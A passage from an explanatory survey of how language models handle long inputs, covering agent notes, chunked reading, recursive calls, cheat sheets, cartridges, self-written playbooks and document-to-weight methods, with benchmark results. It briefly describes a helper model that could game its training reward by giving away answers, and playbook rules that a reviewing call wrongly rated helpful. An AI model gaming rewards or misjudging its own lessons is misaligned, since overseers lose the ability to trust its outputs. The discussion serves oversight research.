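The notes matter more when an agent has to gather evidence over many steps. FRAMES has 824 questions, each of which requires facts from two to fifteen Wikipedia articles. With the full history in the conversation, Opus answered 81.0% correctly and GPT-5.6 Sol 90.2%. Each limit that Belcak and colleagues tried lowered these scores:

| Limit in tokens | Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
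|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0 | 90.2 |
| 48,000 | 79.7 | 88.7 |
| 32,000 | 79.4 | 88.0 |
| 24,000 | 77.3 | 86.9 |
| 16,000 | 79.6 | 87.1 |

The losses are small, and some may be chance. Scores were about 1.5 points lower even at 48,000 tokens, where most runs ended before writing a note. But scores were lower in all eight comparisons.

Weaker models lost more. The researchers also tested five models with downloadable weights, in compressed versions that run on a desktop machine. They used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems in which the model has to change a program's code to make hidden tests pass. With a 16,000-token limit, all five solved fewer problems than with their full history. Four lost between 3.6 and 13.4 percentage points. The fifth, Qwen 3 Coder Next, fell from 53.0% (265 problems) to 3.6% (18 problems). It wrote so much at each step that it had little room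 left to make progress between one note and the next. With 32,000 tokens, it solved 40.4%.

The strong models lost little or no performance even when a new conversation took over after every command. The largest context in a typical run was then only 7,000 to 9,000 tokens. On SWE-bench Verified, Opus went from 70.0% to 70.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol from 84.4% to 82.4%. On Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 command-line tasks, Opus rose from 47.2% to 51.8% and GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 87.6% to 84.3%, a loss of three tasks. Software work suits this method because the changed files stay on the disk, so a note can point to them instead of including their contents.

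Belcak and colleagues themselves describe a task in which an agent repeatedly uses a tool that tosses a coin, and later has to report the result of one particular toss. Notes must fail here because a note of fixed length can't hold an unlimited sequence of tosses. They instead save the whole history in a file and let the agent search it, which works because the agent knows which line it needs. Searching the file would help much less with the hidden parity, where the agent would have to go through it thousands of times.

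### How much of this is learning from context

Of the 503 questions in LongBench v2, 81 require the model to learn something from the text: 40 are about user guides, 21 ask for a label after many labelled examples, and 20 ask for a translation from Kalamang or Zhuang. Belcak and colleagues don't report a separate score for these 81. If short contexts had lowered that score by 10 points, the overall score would have dropped by only 1.6 points, which is less than the margin of error.

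The way Bai and colleagues built the benchmark also favours selective reading. They told question writers to avoid questions that require counting many items, which are among the clearest cases where every part of a text matters. But they also rejected simple look-up questions, and in their tests retrieval was not always enough. GPT-4o's best score with retrieval came from the longest selection they tried, 128,000 tokens of retrieved passages, and was still slightly below its score without retrieval. Two other models did better with 32,000 retrieved tokens than with a full 128,000-token window.

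A separate score for the 81 questions comes from Eltahir, Obayd and colleagues (2026), in *Periscope*. Their method is also much closer to strict isolation, because the first round of calls passes no notes and the model doesn't choose what to read. They cut the text into chunks of 500 tokens and arrange them in a square. With nine chunks, it looks like this:

```
        S1   S2   S3
L1       1    2    3
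L2       4    5    6
L3       7    8    9
```

The model answers the question once for each row and once for each column, in separate calls. A row is a continuous stretch of text, while a column is a sample from the whole of it. Besides the answer options, the model can choose an option that means "no evidence here". The score of an option in a call is the logarithm of its probability minus the logarithm of the probability of "no evidence". If Lᵢ(y) and Sⱼ(y) are the scores of option y in row i and column j, its total is

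score(y) = maxᵢ Lᵢ(y) + maxⱼ Sⱼ(y)

If row L2 and column S3 both strongly support the same option, the evidence is probably in chunk 6, where they cross. In a final call, the model reads only the most promising chunks, as many as one row contains, and answers the question. A text of 150,000 tokens takes 36 calls of about 9,000 tokens each, plus a final call of the same size.

On LongBench v2 as a whole, Qwen3.5-4B scored 41.9% this way, the same as its best score with a long window. It scored 33.0% when the same number of chunks were picked at random. On the 81 questions about learning from context, its score fell from 54.3% with a long window to 49.4% with short calls, while the larger Qwen3.5-27B's score rose from 59.3% to 64.2%. Each change is a difference of four questions. Short calls therefore show no consistent loss on these tasks, but a moderate loss could easily go undetected with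 so few questions.

The method assumes that a single passage can establish the answer. This is often true of multiple-choice questions about a document, but not of questions that require a count over the whole text.

### Questions that depend on every line

OOLONG is a benchmark built from such questions. Each document is a long list of items, and the model has to label nearly all of them and then combine the labels, for example to find the most common type. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) used 50 OOLONG tasks to test a method in which a model divides the work itself. The text is stored as a variable in a programming environment. The model receives only a short description of the text, such as its length and first few words, and writes code to examine it. The code can cut the text into slices, call a model on each slice in a loop, and store the answers in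 other variables. Only a short extract of any printed output goes back to the main model.

The researchers used GPT-5 as the main model and the cheaper GPT-5 mini for the calls on slices of the input. They also made a harder version of OOLONG, called OOLONG-Pairs, in which the answer is a list of pairs of items. BrowseComp-Plus requires only a few facts from a thousand documents.

| Method | OOLONG (131K tokens) | OOLONG-Pairs (32K) | BrowseComp-Plus (6M–11M) |
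|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with the text in its prompt | 44.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Code, without calls on slices | 36.0 | 43.9 | 88.0 |
| Code, with calls on slices | 56.0 | 58.0 | 91.3 |
| The same, with calls nested up to three deep | 58.0 | 76.0 | 92.0 |

GPT-5 scored zero on BrowseComp-Plus only because the documents did not fit in its window. Once the model could search them with code, adding model calls on slices of the text helped little. On OOLONG, code without these calls did worse than putting the full text in the prompt, and code with them did better. Code can count labels but can't easily decide which label fits an item, and without the calls the models relied on keywords. The most striking result is on OOLONG-Pairs, where GPT-5 failed almost completely with the text in its prompt, even though the text took up only a fraction of its window.

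The slices can still be long. The instructions suggest about 200,000 characters per call, or roughly 50,000 tokens. The method also depends on the model writing good code. With Qwen3-Coder as the main model, the OOLONG score rose from 36.0 to 48.0 with one level of calls but dropped to 26.0 with two. Zhang and colleagues attribute such drops to the model's frequent syntax errors, which spread to the nested calls.

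Sandlund (2026), in *Trained Agentic Context Management*, removed the programming environment and made the pieces much smaller. The model has two tools, one that reads a range of the document and one that starts a fresh copy of the model with a written instruction. No copy can use more than 8,000 tokens. Strong models used these tools badly without training. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 cost more than $300 on a 100-question test because it started huge numbers of copies, and it then overcounted.

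Sandlund therefore fine-tuned Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a small model, on artificial examples of two ways to divide a text. When order doesn't matter, each copy passes half of its range to each of two new copies until the pieces are small enough to read, and the results are added up on the way back. When order matters, a copy reads one slice, updates a running record and hands it to the next copy along with the rest of the text. These are the scores out of 100, with GPT-5.4 reading the whole document in one call:

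| Document length in tokens | 10K | 40K | 80K | 160K | 320K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OOLONG, GPT-5.4 | 71.8 | 60.0 | 53.9 | 55.6 | 47.9 |
| OOLONG, small model in 8K pieces | 60.6 | 53.5 | 56.1 | 46.4 | 47.0 |
| RULER, GPT-5.4 | 95.4 | 95.4 | 95.4 | 92.9 | 95.4 |
| RULER, small model in 8K pieces | 94.9 | 92.9 | 88.5 | 86.8 | 85.8 |

On OOLONG, the small model roughly caught up with GPT-5.4 on long documents, mainly because GPT-5.4 did worse as documents got longer. Each OOLONG score is based on only 30 questions, so a nine-point gap at 160,000 tokens may be due to chance. The small model had trained on documents of at most 14,000 tokens, which makes its results at 320,000 tokens more impressive.

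Its losses on RULER came from specific tasks. It found hidden facts perfectly at every length, but when it had to name the most common words in a text, its score fell from 100 at 10,000 tokens to 18 at 320,000. Sandlund explains that the model chose to combine results in a way that loses information. If each copy reports only the ten most frequent words in its piece, for example, a word that comes eleventh in every piece disappears, even though it may be among the most common in the whole text. Passing on complete counts would avoid this but take up more of the 8,000 tokens. On a task that requires following a chain of variable assignments through the text, the score fell from 100 to 64.

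The same could happen with labelled examples or a grammar. A weak pattern that appears in every slice may never look important enough for any one call to report. Adding up partial results works only if each call is told in advance what to count.

### What reading on demand keeps of isolation

These methods all use short calls, but they differ in what a call can see. The subquestions that Radhakrishnan and colleagues used in 2023 serve as a point of comparison:

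| Method | Sees the original question | Who chooses its text | What it gets from other calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate subquestions (2023) | No | It has no text | Earlier answers copied into the subquestion |
| Eltahir and colleagues, first round | Yes | A fixed rule | Nothing |
| Sandlund, when order doesn't matter | Only as the calling copy puts it | The calling copy | Its instruction and the answers of copies it started |
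| Belcak and colleagues | Yes | The model itself | Notes on everything so far |

Reading on demand keeps some of the benefits for a reviewer. The log records each search and each passage the agent printed, so the reviewer can see which text was in the model's context when it reached a conclusion. A note with exact locations lets the reviewer go back to the source. A new conversation starts without the old one, so any earlier reasoning it uses has to be in the note or the files, where people can read it. But a call is still much longer than a page. A context of 16,000 tokens holds about 12,000 words of English, and even the runs with one command per conversation typically reached more than 5,000.

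The steps are not independent. Every conversation contains the original question, so a wrong answer that the user suggests in the question can influence all of them. An agent that has noted a wrong answer early may also search for passages that support it, and each later step can look sound to a reviewer who checks it alone. The reviewer would need to know which searches the agent never tried, and the log doesn't record those.

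*Context Language Models* (2026) moves further from isolation by letting the model edit its entire context as a file. The model can delete or rewrite any part of it and start other agents by creating more such files. A reviewer would need a copy of the file from a given step to know what the model saw at that step.

*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter kind of recursion and shows what is lost when a step has access to more than it needs. Each subproblem opens a fresh context that contains only its own description, and only the answer returns. To compute add(square(double(2)), 1), keeping only the last digit of each result, one call doubles 2 to get 4, another squares 4 and returns 6, and the outer call adds 1 to get 7. The call that squares 4 has no information about the addition.

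An isolated model's next output has the form g(Π(x)), where x is everything written so far and Π(x) is the part that the current call can see. The model therefore gives the same output whenever the visible part is the same, regardless of the surrounding text. If it has learned to solve a subproblem correctly in one calculation, it will also solve it in any other. A model that sees everything can learn the same rule, but it can also learn a shortcut, such as copying a number that happened to match the answer in training. Yang and colleagues prove that if such a shortcut is simpler than the simplest rule that uses only the visible part, it must give a wrong answer to some subproblem from the training data once the surrounding text is removed.

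They trained small models from scratch on calculations whose written steps took up to 595 tokens, then tested them on longer ones. Within the training range, the isolated model and the one that saw everything were both almost always right. On calculations 1.5 to 2 times as long as the limit, the isolated model got 99.6% right and the other got 14.2%, little better than guessing a digit. Beyond five times the limit, the scores were 76.4% and 9.7%. The isolated model did worse there because some of its subproblems were also longer than any it had trained on.

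These were toy models trained to work in isolation, so the size of the gap may not carry over to a large model that is just given a shorter prompt. The guarantee, however, depends only on what each call receives as input, and an agent that carries notes between calls doesn't have it. Two runs of Belcak and colleagues' agent could print the same 36 lines of the Kalamang grammar and draw different conclusions from them because their notes differed.

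## Condensing what many examples teach

An agent that searches a file has to search it again for every question. The alternative is to work through the material once, write down the lessons and include them in every later call. Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, first proposed this method for humans who could never read all the data themselves.

### A text that helps people predict the data

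In *Learning the prior*, Paul Christiano (2020) considers someone who has a large set of past forecasting questions with their answers and wants predictions for the coming years. A neural network trained on the old questions will apply whatever rule its training happened to find, which may be one that no sensible person would trust on new questions. A person who had studied the same data would probably generalise better, but nobody can study billions of examples.

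Christiano's answer is to search for a few pages of background text, z, that would let a person predict the old answers without having seen them. The best text is the one with the highest value of

log prior(z) + Σ log P(y | x, z)

Here prior(z) is the probability people give the text z before they see the data. P(y | x, z) is the probability a person gives the correct answer y to question x when taking z as true, and the sum runs over all the examples. The first part is higher for texts that people find plausible, and the second is higher for texts that help them predict the answers.

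Asking people for all these judgements would take too long, so one model learns to imitate their plausibility judgements and another their predictions. Once the search finds the best text, people use it to answer a random sample of the new questions, and a final model learns from those answers to handle the rest. Nobody has to consider more than one example at a time, so each judgement is an isolated step informed by a shared text.

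Beth Barnes (2021), in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')*, explains the idea with photos of dogs. In the labelled photos, every husky happens to stand on snow. In the new photos, some stand on grass. A network could learn that a white lower half means "husky", which works perfectly until the snow is gone. Here is the calculation for three possible texts, with invented probabilities and logarithms to base 10:

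| Text | Prior | Probability given to each correct label | Score with 10 photos | Score with 100 photos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A husky is a fluffy dog that looks like a wolf | 1 in 10 | 0.90 | −1.5 | −5.6 |
| A photo with a white lower half shows a husky | 1 in 10,000 | 0.99 | −4.0 | −4.4 |
| A husky is a fluffy, wolf-like dog, and in these photos it stands on snow | 1 in 100 | 0.99 | −2.0 | −2.4 |

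With ten photos, the first text scores about −1.5, with −1 from the prior and about −0.05 from each label. The sensible description scores highest with so few photos. With 100, the snow rule scores higher than the sensible description because its slightly better predictions add up, while its low prior counts only once. The third text then scores higher than both, and a person who has read it would still recognise a husky on grass. The method therefore needs both people with good judgement and a search good enough to find the third text.

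That search is one of the main unsolved problems. Training improves a network's weights in small numerical steps, but text can't be adjusted that gradually. Barnes also doubts that words can hold everything a network learns. Someone could write a guide to dog breeds, though it would be clumsy, but it is much less clear how to write one for protein folding. One alternative is to let z be a network with written labels on its parts, such as "this unit detects ears". People would then have to notice if a label were wrong, for instance if a unit labeled as detecting huskies actually detected snow.

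Christiano at first imagined that z might grow into a whole library, which people would consult with the help of other models. In later comments under the essay, he expected it to be about as large as a neural network's weights and conceded that it might have to look a lot like them. He also agreed with a reader that the scheme controls only the average quality of the answers, so a model that very rarely gave a disastrous answer could pass through training unnoticed.

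### A language that only the model knows

In a second essay from 2020, *"Unsupervised" translation as a safety problem*, Christiano applied the idea to translation. Suppose a model has read a lot of English and Klingon, the alien language from Star Trek, but no translations between them. Suppose also that no person speaks both. The model may well know what a Klingon sentence means, but its trainers can't tell a good translation from a bad one.

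Letting two models argue in front of a human judge doesn't easily solve this. If one says that "qapla" means "great success" and the other says "minor success", no single sentence shows which is right. The evidence is weak hints spread across many sentences, and using each hint requires agreement about all the other words in its sentence. A model may also have no record of where its sense of a word came from, just as a fluent speaker of Spanish can't list the conversations that taught them a verb.

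Christiano suggests training a helper model that explains Klingon phrases, an idea the essay calls a "vague hope". A person reads a Klingon text with the helper's explanations and guesses the next word, and training rewards the helper when the guess is right. Once the explanations are good enough, the person uses them to judge translations.

A reader pointed out that the helper could cheat. If the next word is Klingon for "pineapple", it could give the answer or invent a story about a spiky fruit that people put on pizza. Either would produce the right guess without explaining the text. Only the plausibility part of the formula can rule this out, and according to the essay, nobody had a credible way to specify it. A reply in the same discussion suggests that a crude version might be enough for translation, because people can at least require the helper to mostly explain what terms mean.

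Visser's Kalamang grammar is roughly this kind of lesson, with a linguist as the helper. The linguist who translated Kanuri with a grammar scored low, which suggests that such a book may teach a reader little.

### Cheat sheets

The simplest working version skips the search and has a model write the lesson in one go. In *Distilling Many-Shot In-Context Learning into a Cheat Sheet*, Honda, Murakami and Zhang (2025) gave GPT-4.1 all the worked examples for a task and told it to prepare a cheat sheet for a test in which it could not look at them. They also told it to pick out the examples it found hardest and leave out anything easy. Each later call included the cheat sheet, the question, and two examples showing the answer format.

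The researchers used eight tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, including working out what a pronoun refers to, naming shapes from drawing code and recommending films. Each task had 100 or 150 worked examples. These are the averages over the eight tasks:

| Material in the prompt | Accuracy (%) | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 8 examples | 87.1 | 2,334 |
| All 100 or 150 examples | 91.0 | 42,461 |
| 8 examples retrieved by shared words (BM25) | 86.9 | 2,024 |
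| 8 examples retrieved by similar meaning | 89.1 | 2,294 |
| Cheat sheet and 2 examples | 90.0 | 2,036 |

The cheat sheet kept about three quarters of the full set's gain over eight examples, at about a twentieth of the length. The eight tests had 787 questions in total, so a one-point difference could be chance. The researchers chose these tasks because the full set had beaten eight examples in a trial run. Neither more examples nor a cheat sheet helped GPT-4.1 on two sets of maths problems and one set of graduate-level science questions.

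One advantage of the sheet over a list of examples is that people can correct it. In the pronoun task, the right answer is sometimes "ambiguous", but the model kept using common sense to pick a noun. Honda and colleagues found the passage that encouraged this, deleted it and added an instruction to ignore outside knowledge. This one edit corrected the lesson for every later call. Accuracy rose from 87.0% to 89.7%, but the size of the gain means little because it is small and they apparently found the fault by studying mistakes on the same test.

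The sheet for recommending films includes advice to prefer the most famous film from the same decade, and a list of 15 titles to fall back on when in doubt, starting with *The Shawshank Redemption*. With this sheet the model scored 93.7%. Like the snow rule for huskies, the advice predicts the answers to these questions well but doesn't explain well what makes two films similar. It would probably fail on a collection of obscure films. A model with all 150 examples in its prompt might use the same shortcut, but nobody could see that by reading the examples, as they can by reading the sheet.

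Lessons written by one model can also help another. When Gemini 2.0 Flash used the sheets written by GPT-4.1, it improved on most of the tasks where more examples helped it.

### A trained memory of the Kalamang book

All eight of these tasks depend on rules or habits of judgement that fit on a few pages. But a page or two can't hold the thousands of words in a language. *Cartridges* describes a larger kind of lesson that keeps more detail, but people can't read it.

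A cartridge is a set of numerical records that replaces the much larger set a model normally stores as it reads a text. Training adjusts the cartridge, but not the model's own weights, until the model behaves as if it had read the whole text. The researchers first tried training the cartridge simply to reproduce the text. The model could then reproduce it almost perfectly but did badly on other kinds of questions about it.

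They therefore trained the cartridge on tens of thousands of short conversations that the model generated about the text. For each conversation, a program picks a passage of 512 to 4,096 tokens. One copy of the model is given the passage and writes a request about it, and a second copy, also given the passage, responds. Training then adjusts the cartridge so that the model, given the cartridge instead of the passage, assigns each next token about the same probability as the copy that had the passage. On the Kalamang book, using five general types of request, such as asking for a summary or a practical use, gave a translation score of 32.0, compared with 24.1 for one type.

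The researchers used a Llama model with 8 billion weights and a window of 128,000 tokens, too small for the 484,000 tokens of the Kalamang grammar's source files. With a cartridge made from the whole book, the model translated into English about as well as it did with a 60,000-token version in its prompt, which the benchmark's creators had cut down to the material relevant to translation. With the cartridge, it scored 11.0 chrF points higher than with the first 130,000 tokens of the book.

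The cartridge thus replaced both the human selection and the long prompt, and no single call during its training had to process more than one short passage. Making a good cartridge for this model took about 30 minutes on eight H100 graphics processors, far more computation than processing the same text once.

### Playbooks that agents write for themselves

Agents that carry out many similar tasks can record their lessons in a playbook, which grows as they work. A playbook serves all later tasks, unlike the notes an agent writes to itself during one task.

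Having the model rewrite the whole playbook after each task can erase most of it. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports a case from AppWorld, a set of tasks in which an agent writes code to operate apps such as e-mail. After 60 steps, the playbook had 18,282 tokens and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. The next rewrite cut the playbook to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% that the agent scored without a playbook.

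The ACE method keeps the lessons as separate numbered items. After each task, one model call reviews the attempt and draws lessons from it, and another turns these into new items. Ordinary code then adds them to the list, so no model ever rewrites the whole list. Each item has counters for how often the model has marked it as helpful or harmful. In the AppWorld tests, filling the prompt with solved examples raised DeepSeek-V3.1's average score from 42.4 to 46.0. ACE did better than this and other methods, by an average of 10.6% on agent tasks and 8.6% on financial ones.

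*Reliable Memory from Unstable Growth* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), a later and more demanding test, found that such playbooks are unreliable. Three models grew playbooks with ACE, three times for each of eleven combinations of model, benchmark and feedback type. Of the first playbooks from each combination, five helped, two made little difference and four did harm. The worst of all the playbooks lowered a model's score by 69.6 points.

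The same procedure could also produce very different results when the same tasks came in a different order. In one AppWorld setting, the agent scored 78.4 without a playbook and 82.5, 58.9 and 30.0 with the three playbooks it had written.

One harmful group of lessons included a rule to always give a concrete, non-empty answer when finishing a task. Many AppWorld tasks don't ask for an answer, but the model gave one on 69.0% of those tasks with such rules in its prompt, compared with 37.5% without them. The reviewing call had tagged the rule as helpful 123 times and never as harmful. It had evidence that the agent had followed the rule, but not of how the same task would have gone without it.

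Pham and colleagues therefore measured the lessons with an experiment. They sorted each playbook into eight blocks of related lessons. For every practice task, a program included or left out each block at random, as if tossing a coin. The estimated effect of a block is then

average score with the block − average score without it

Because blocks are included at random, the other blocks are about equally common in the runs with a given block and the runs without it. But if each task is either passed or failed, 400 practice runs leave a standard error of up to 5 points, which would hide the effect of most single lessons, so the researchers tested blocks instead. They kept the blocks with a positive effect, compared these shortened playbooks with the full ones and with no playbook on fresh practice tasks, and used whichever did best.

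Across ACE and a second system, the average score was 54.1 without a playbook, 55.5 with a whole playbook and 66.9 with one selected by experiment. When the agent chose which lessons to keep, the average was 53.8. Part of the selected playbook's advantage over the single whole playbook comes from building several and picking the best, and the practice runs require extra computation.

Reading a lesson and measuring its effect are separate checks, and a lesson that has passed only one may still be bad. Christiano's formula includes both. Measuring the score would reveal the problem with the harmful rule about answers, which people would find plausible. The list of famous films raises the score, but few people who read it would accept it as a guide to similar films.

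A playbook can also become very long. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* needed fewer than a quarter as many trial runs as ACE to reach higher accuracy in training, but the contexts it produced ranged from 1,500 tokens to 86,000, which is enough to fill a book.

### Documents as weight updates

The most compact approach stores the examples in a model's weights, so they take up no space in the prompt. Ordinary fine-tuning can do this, but it takes a separate training run for each set of examples. *Doc-to-LoRA* (Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues, 2026) trains a second network to do it in one step. This network takes the internal state of a model that is reading a document and produces a LoRA, a small set of added weights. It is trained to make the model with the added weights, but without the document, answer as the original model does with the document in its prompt.

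The tests used Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google. On questions about short Wikipedia passages, the updated model kept 82.5% of the performance it had with the passage in its prompt. On a test that requires combining facts from several long texts, it kept 85.7%, and each update took about 0.2 seconds. The slower alternative, training on 25 questions that a model had written about each document, took almost eight minutes and kept 74.5%.

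The network splits a long document into chunks, processes each one separately, and places the resulting weights side by side, so a longer document gets a larger update. This lets it handle documents far longer than those it trained on, but it never compares one chunk with another. It should still retain a fact stated in one place, but it might miss a pattern that appears only across many chunks. The test questions are mostly about facts, so they would hardly reveal such a loss.

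Researchers have since extended the method to much larger models. In *Internalizer*, Devine, Ryan and colleagues (2026) produced updates for DeepSeek v4 Flash, which has 284 billion weights, from documents of up to 4,096 tokens. Given the correct text so far and a three-word instruction, the updated model predicted the next token correctly 84.9% of the time, compared with 63.4% without the update. This measures how well the weights hold a text, not whether the model can apply what it teaches. *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) reports better answers about documents than earlier methods of this kind, but the model still did worse than one with the full text in its prompt.

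LatentSkill, another method from 2026, is the closest match to a written lesson. According to Devine and colleagues, it converts the skill files that agents normally reread at every step into weights. They report that an 8-billion-parameter model did better this way than with the same files in its prompt. A person could check the files before the conversion, but not the resulting weights.

### Size, performance and readability

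The studies use different models and tests, so their scores can't rank the methods. They do show what each form gives up:

| Form of the lesson | Performance | Size | Can a person read it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheat sheet | 90.0%, against 91.0% with all examples | About 2,000 tokens instead of 42,000 | Yes |
| Cartridge | About the same as with the text in the prompt | 38.6 times less memory on average | No |
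| Whole playbook | 55.5, against 54.1 without one | Grows with use | Yes, but harmful rules can look sensible |
| Playbook selected by experiment | 66.9, against 54.1 without one | At most the length of a whole playbook | Yes, and each block has a measured effect |
| Doc-to-LoRA | 82.5% to 85.7% of that with the text in the prompt | Under 50 megabytes instead of 12 gigabytes, for a text of 128,000 tokens | No |

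The memory figure in the last row comes from a simple test of finding a hidden number, and accuracy on that test had already begun to fall at that length. The memory savings from cartridges also varied widely around the average. Cartridges needed up to 100 times less memory for questions about scientific papers, but only up to 10 times less for questions about medical records.

Readability also depends on length. A cheat sheet of 2,000 tokens is about three pages, which one person can check in a few minutes. The longest contexts in *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) would take hours to check. Even a short sheet contains only what the model wrote down. Honda and colleagues note that if a rule is too simple and the model falls back on what it learned in training, the sheet won't explain the mistake.

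People can still question the model about the condensed forms they can't read. *Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas* (2026) turns papers into weight updates, then asks the model about their contents without putting the paper in the prompt. An answer shows what the model can report, but it depends on how faithfully the network converted the document. A reviewer who doesn't know that a shortcut exists is also unlikely to ask about it, whereas anyone who reads the sheet can see the list of famous films.

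### Something still has to read the examples

GPT-4.1 had every example in its prompt when it wrote its cheat sheets, so condensing may only move the long context from the call that answers the question to an earlier one.

Most of the cost savings come from that move. Writing a sheet takes one call with about 42,000 tokens of input, and each later question then needs about 40,000 fewer. Leaving aside the tokens generated for the sheet, the method has saved more than it used by the second question. Cartridges take half an hour to train on eight processors, so they need many more questions before they save computation overall. That suits a manual that thousands of people consult but not a document that one person reads once.

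The long call is not always necessary either. ACE draws its lessons from one task at a time, and the Kalamang cartridge came from passages of at most 4,096 tokens. Every conversation adjusted the same cartridge a little, which connected the passages. The cartridges in these experiments were also far larger than a page of notes, at between 0.15 and about 1 gigabyte, and training could return to the same passage many times. The proof about hidden parities therefore does not apply to them. It does apply to a model that reads a stream of examples once and keeps only a short text. Such a model also faces the more ordinary risk of losing most of its notes, as in the collapse from 18,282 tokens to 122.

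It is less certain that a written lesson can replace examples that a model must read together. The cheat sheets came closest to testing this, but their tasks gained only about four points from the full set of examples. Oro would be a harder case because Gemini gained 25 points there between the first and thousandth examples. Much of what it learned must have been vocabulary, which would need a dictionary rather than a page of rules. A step could combine the two, as with the invented grammars, but none of these studies tried this.
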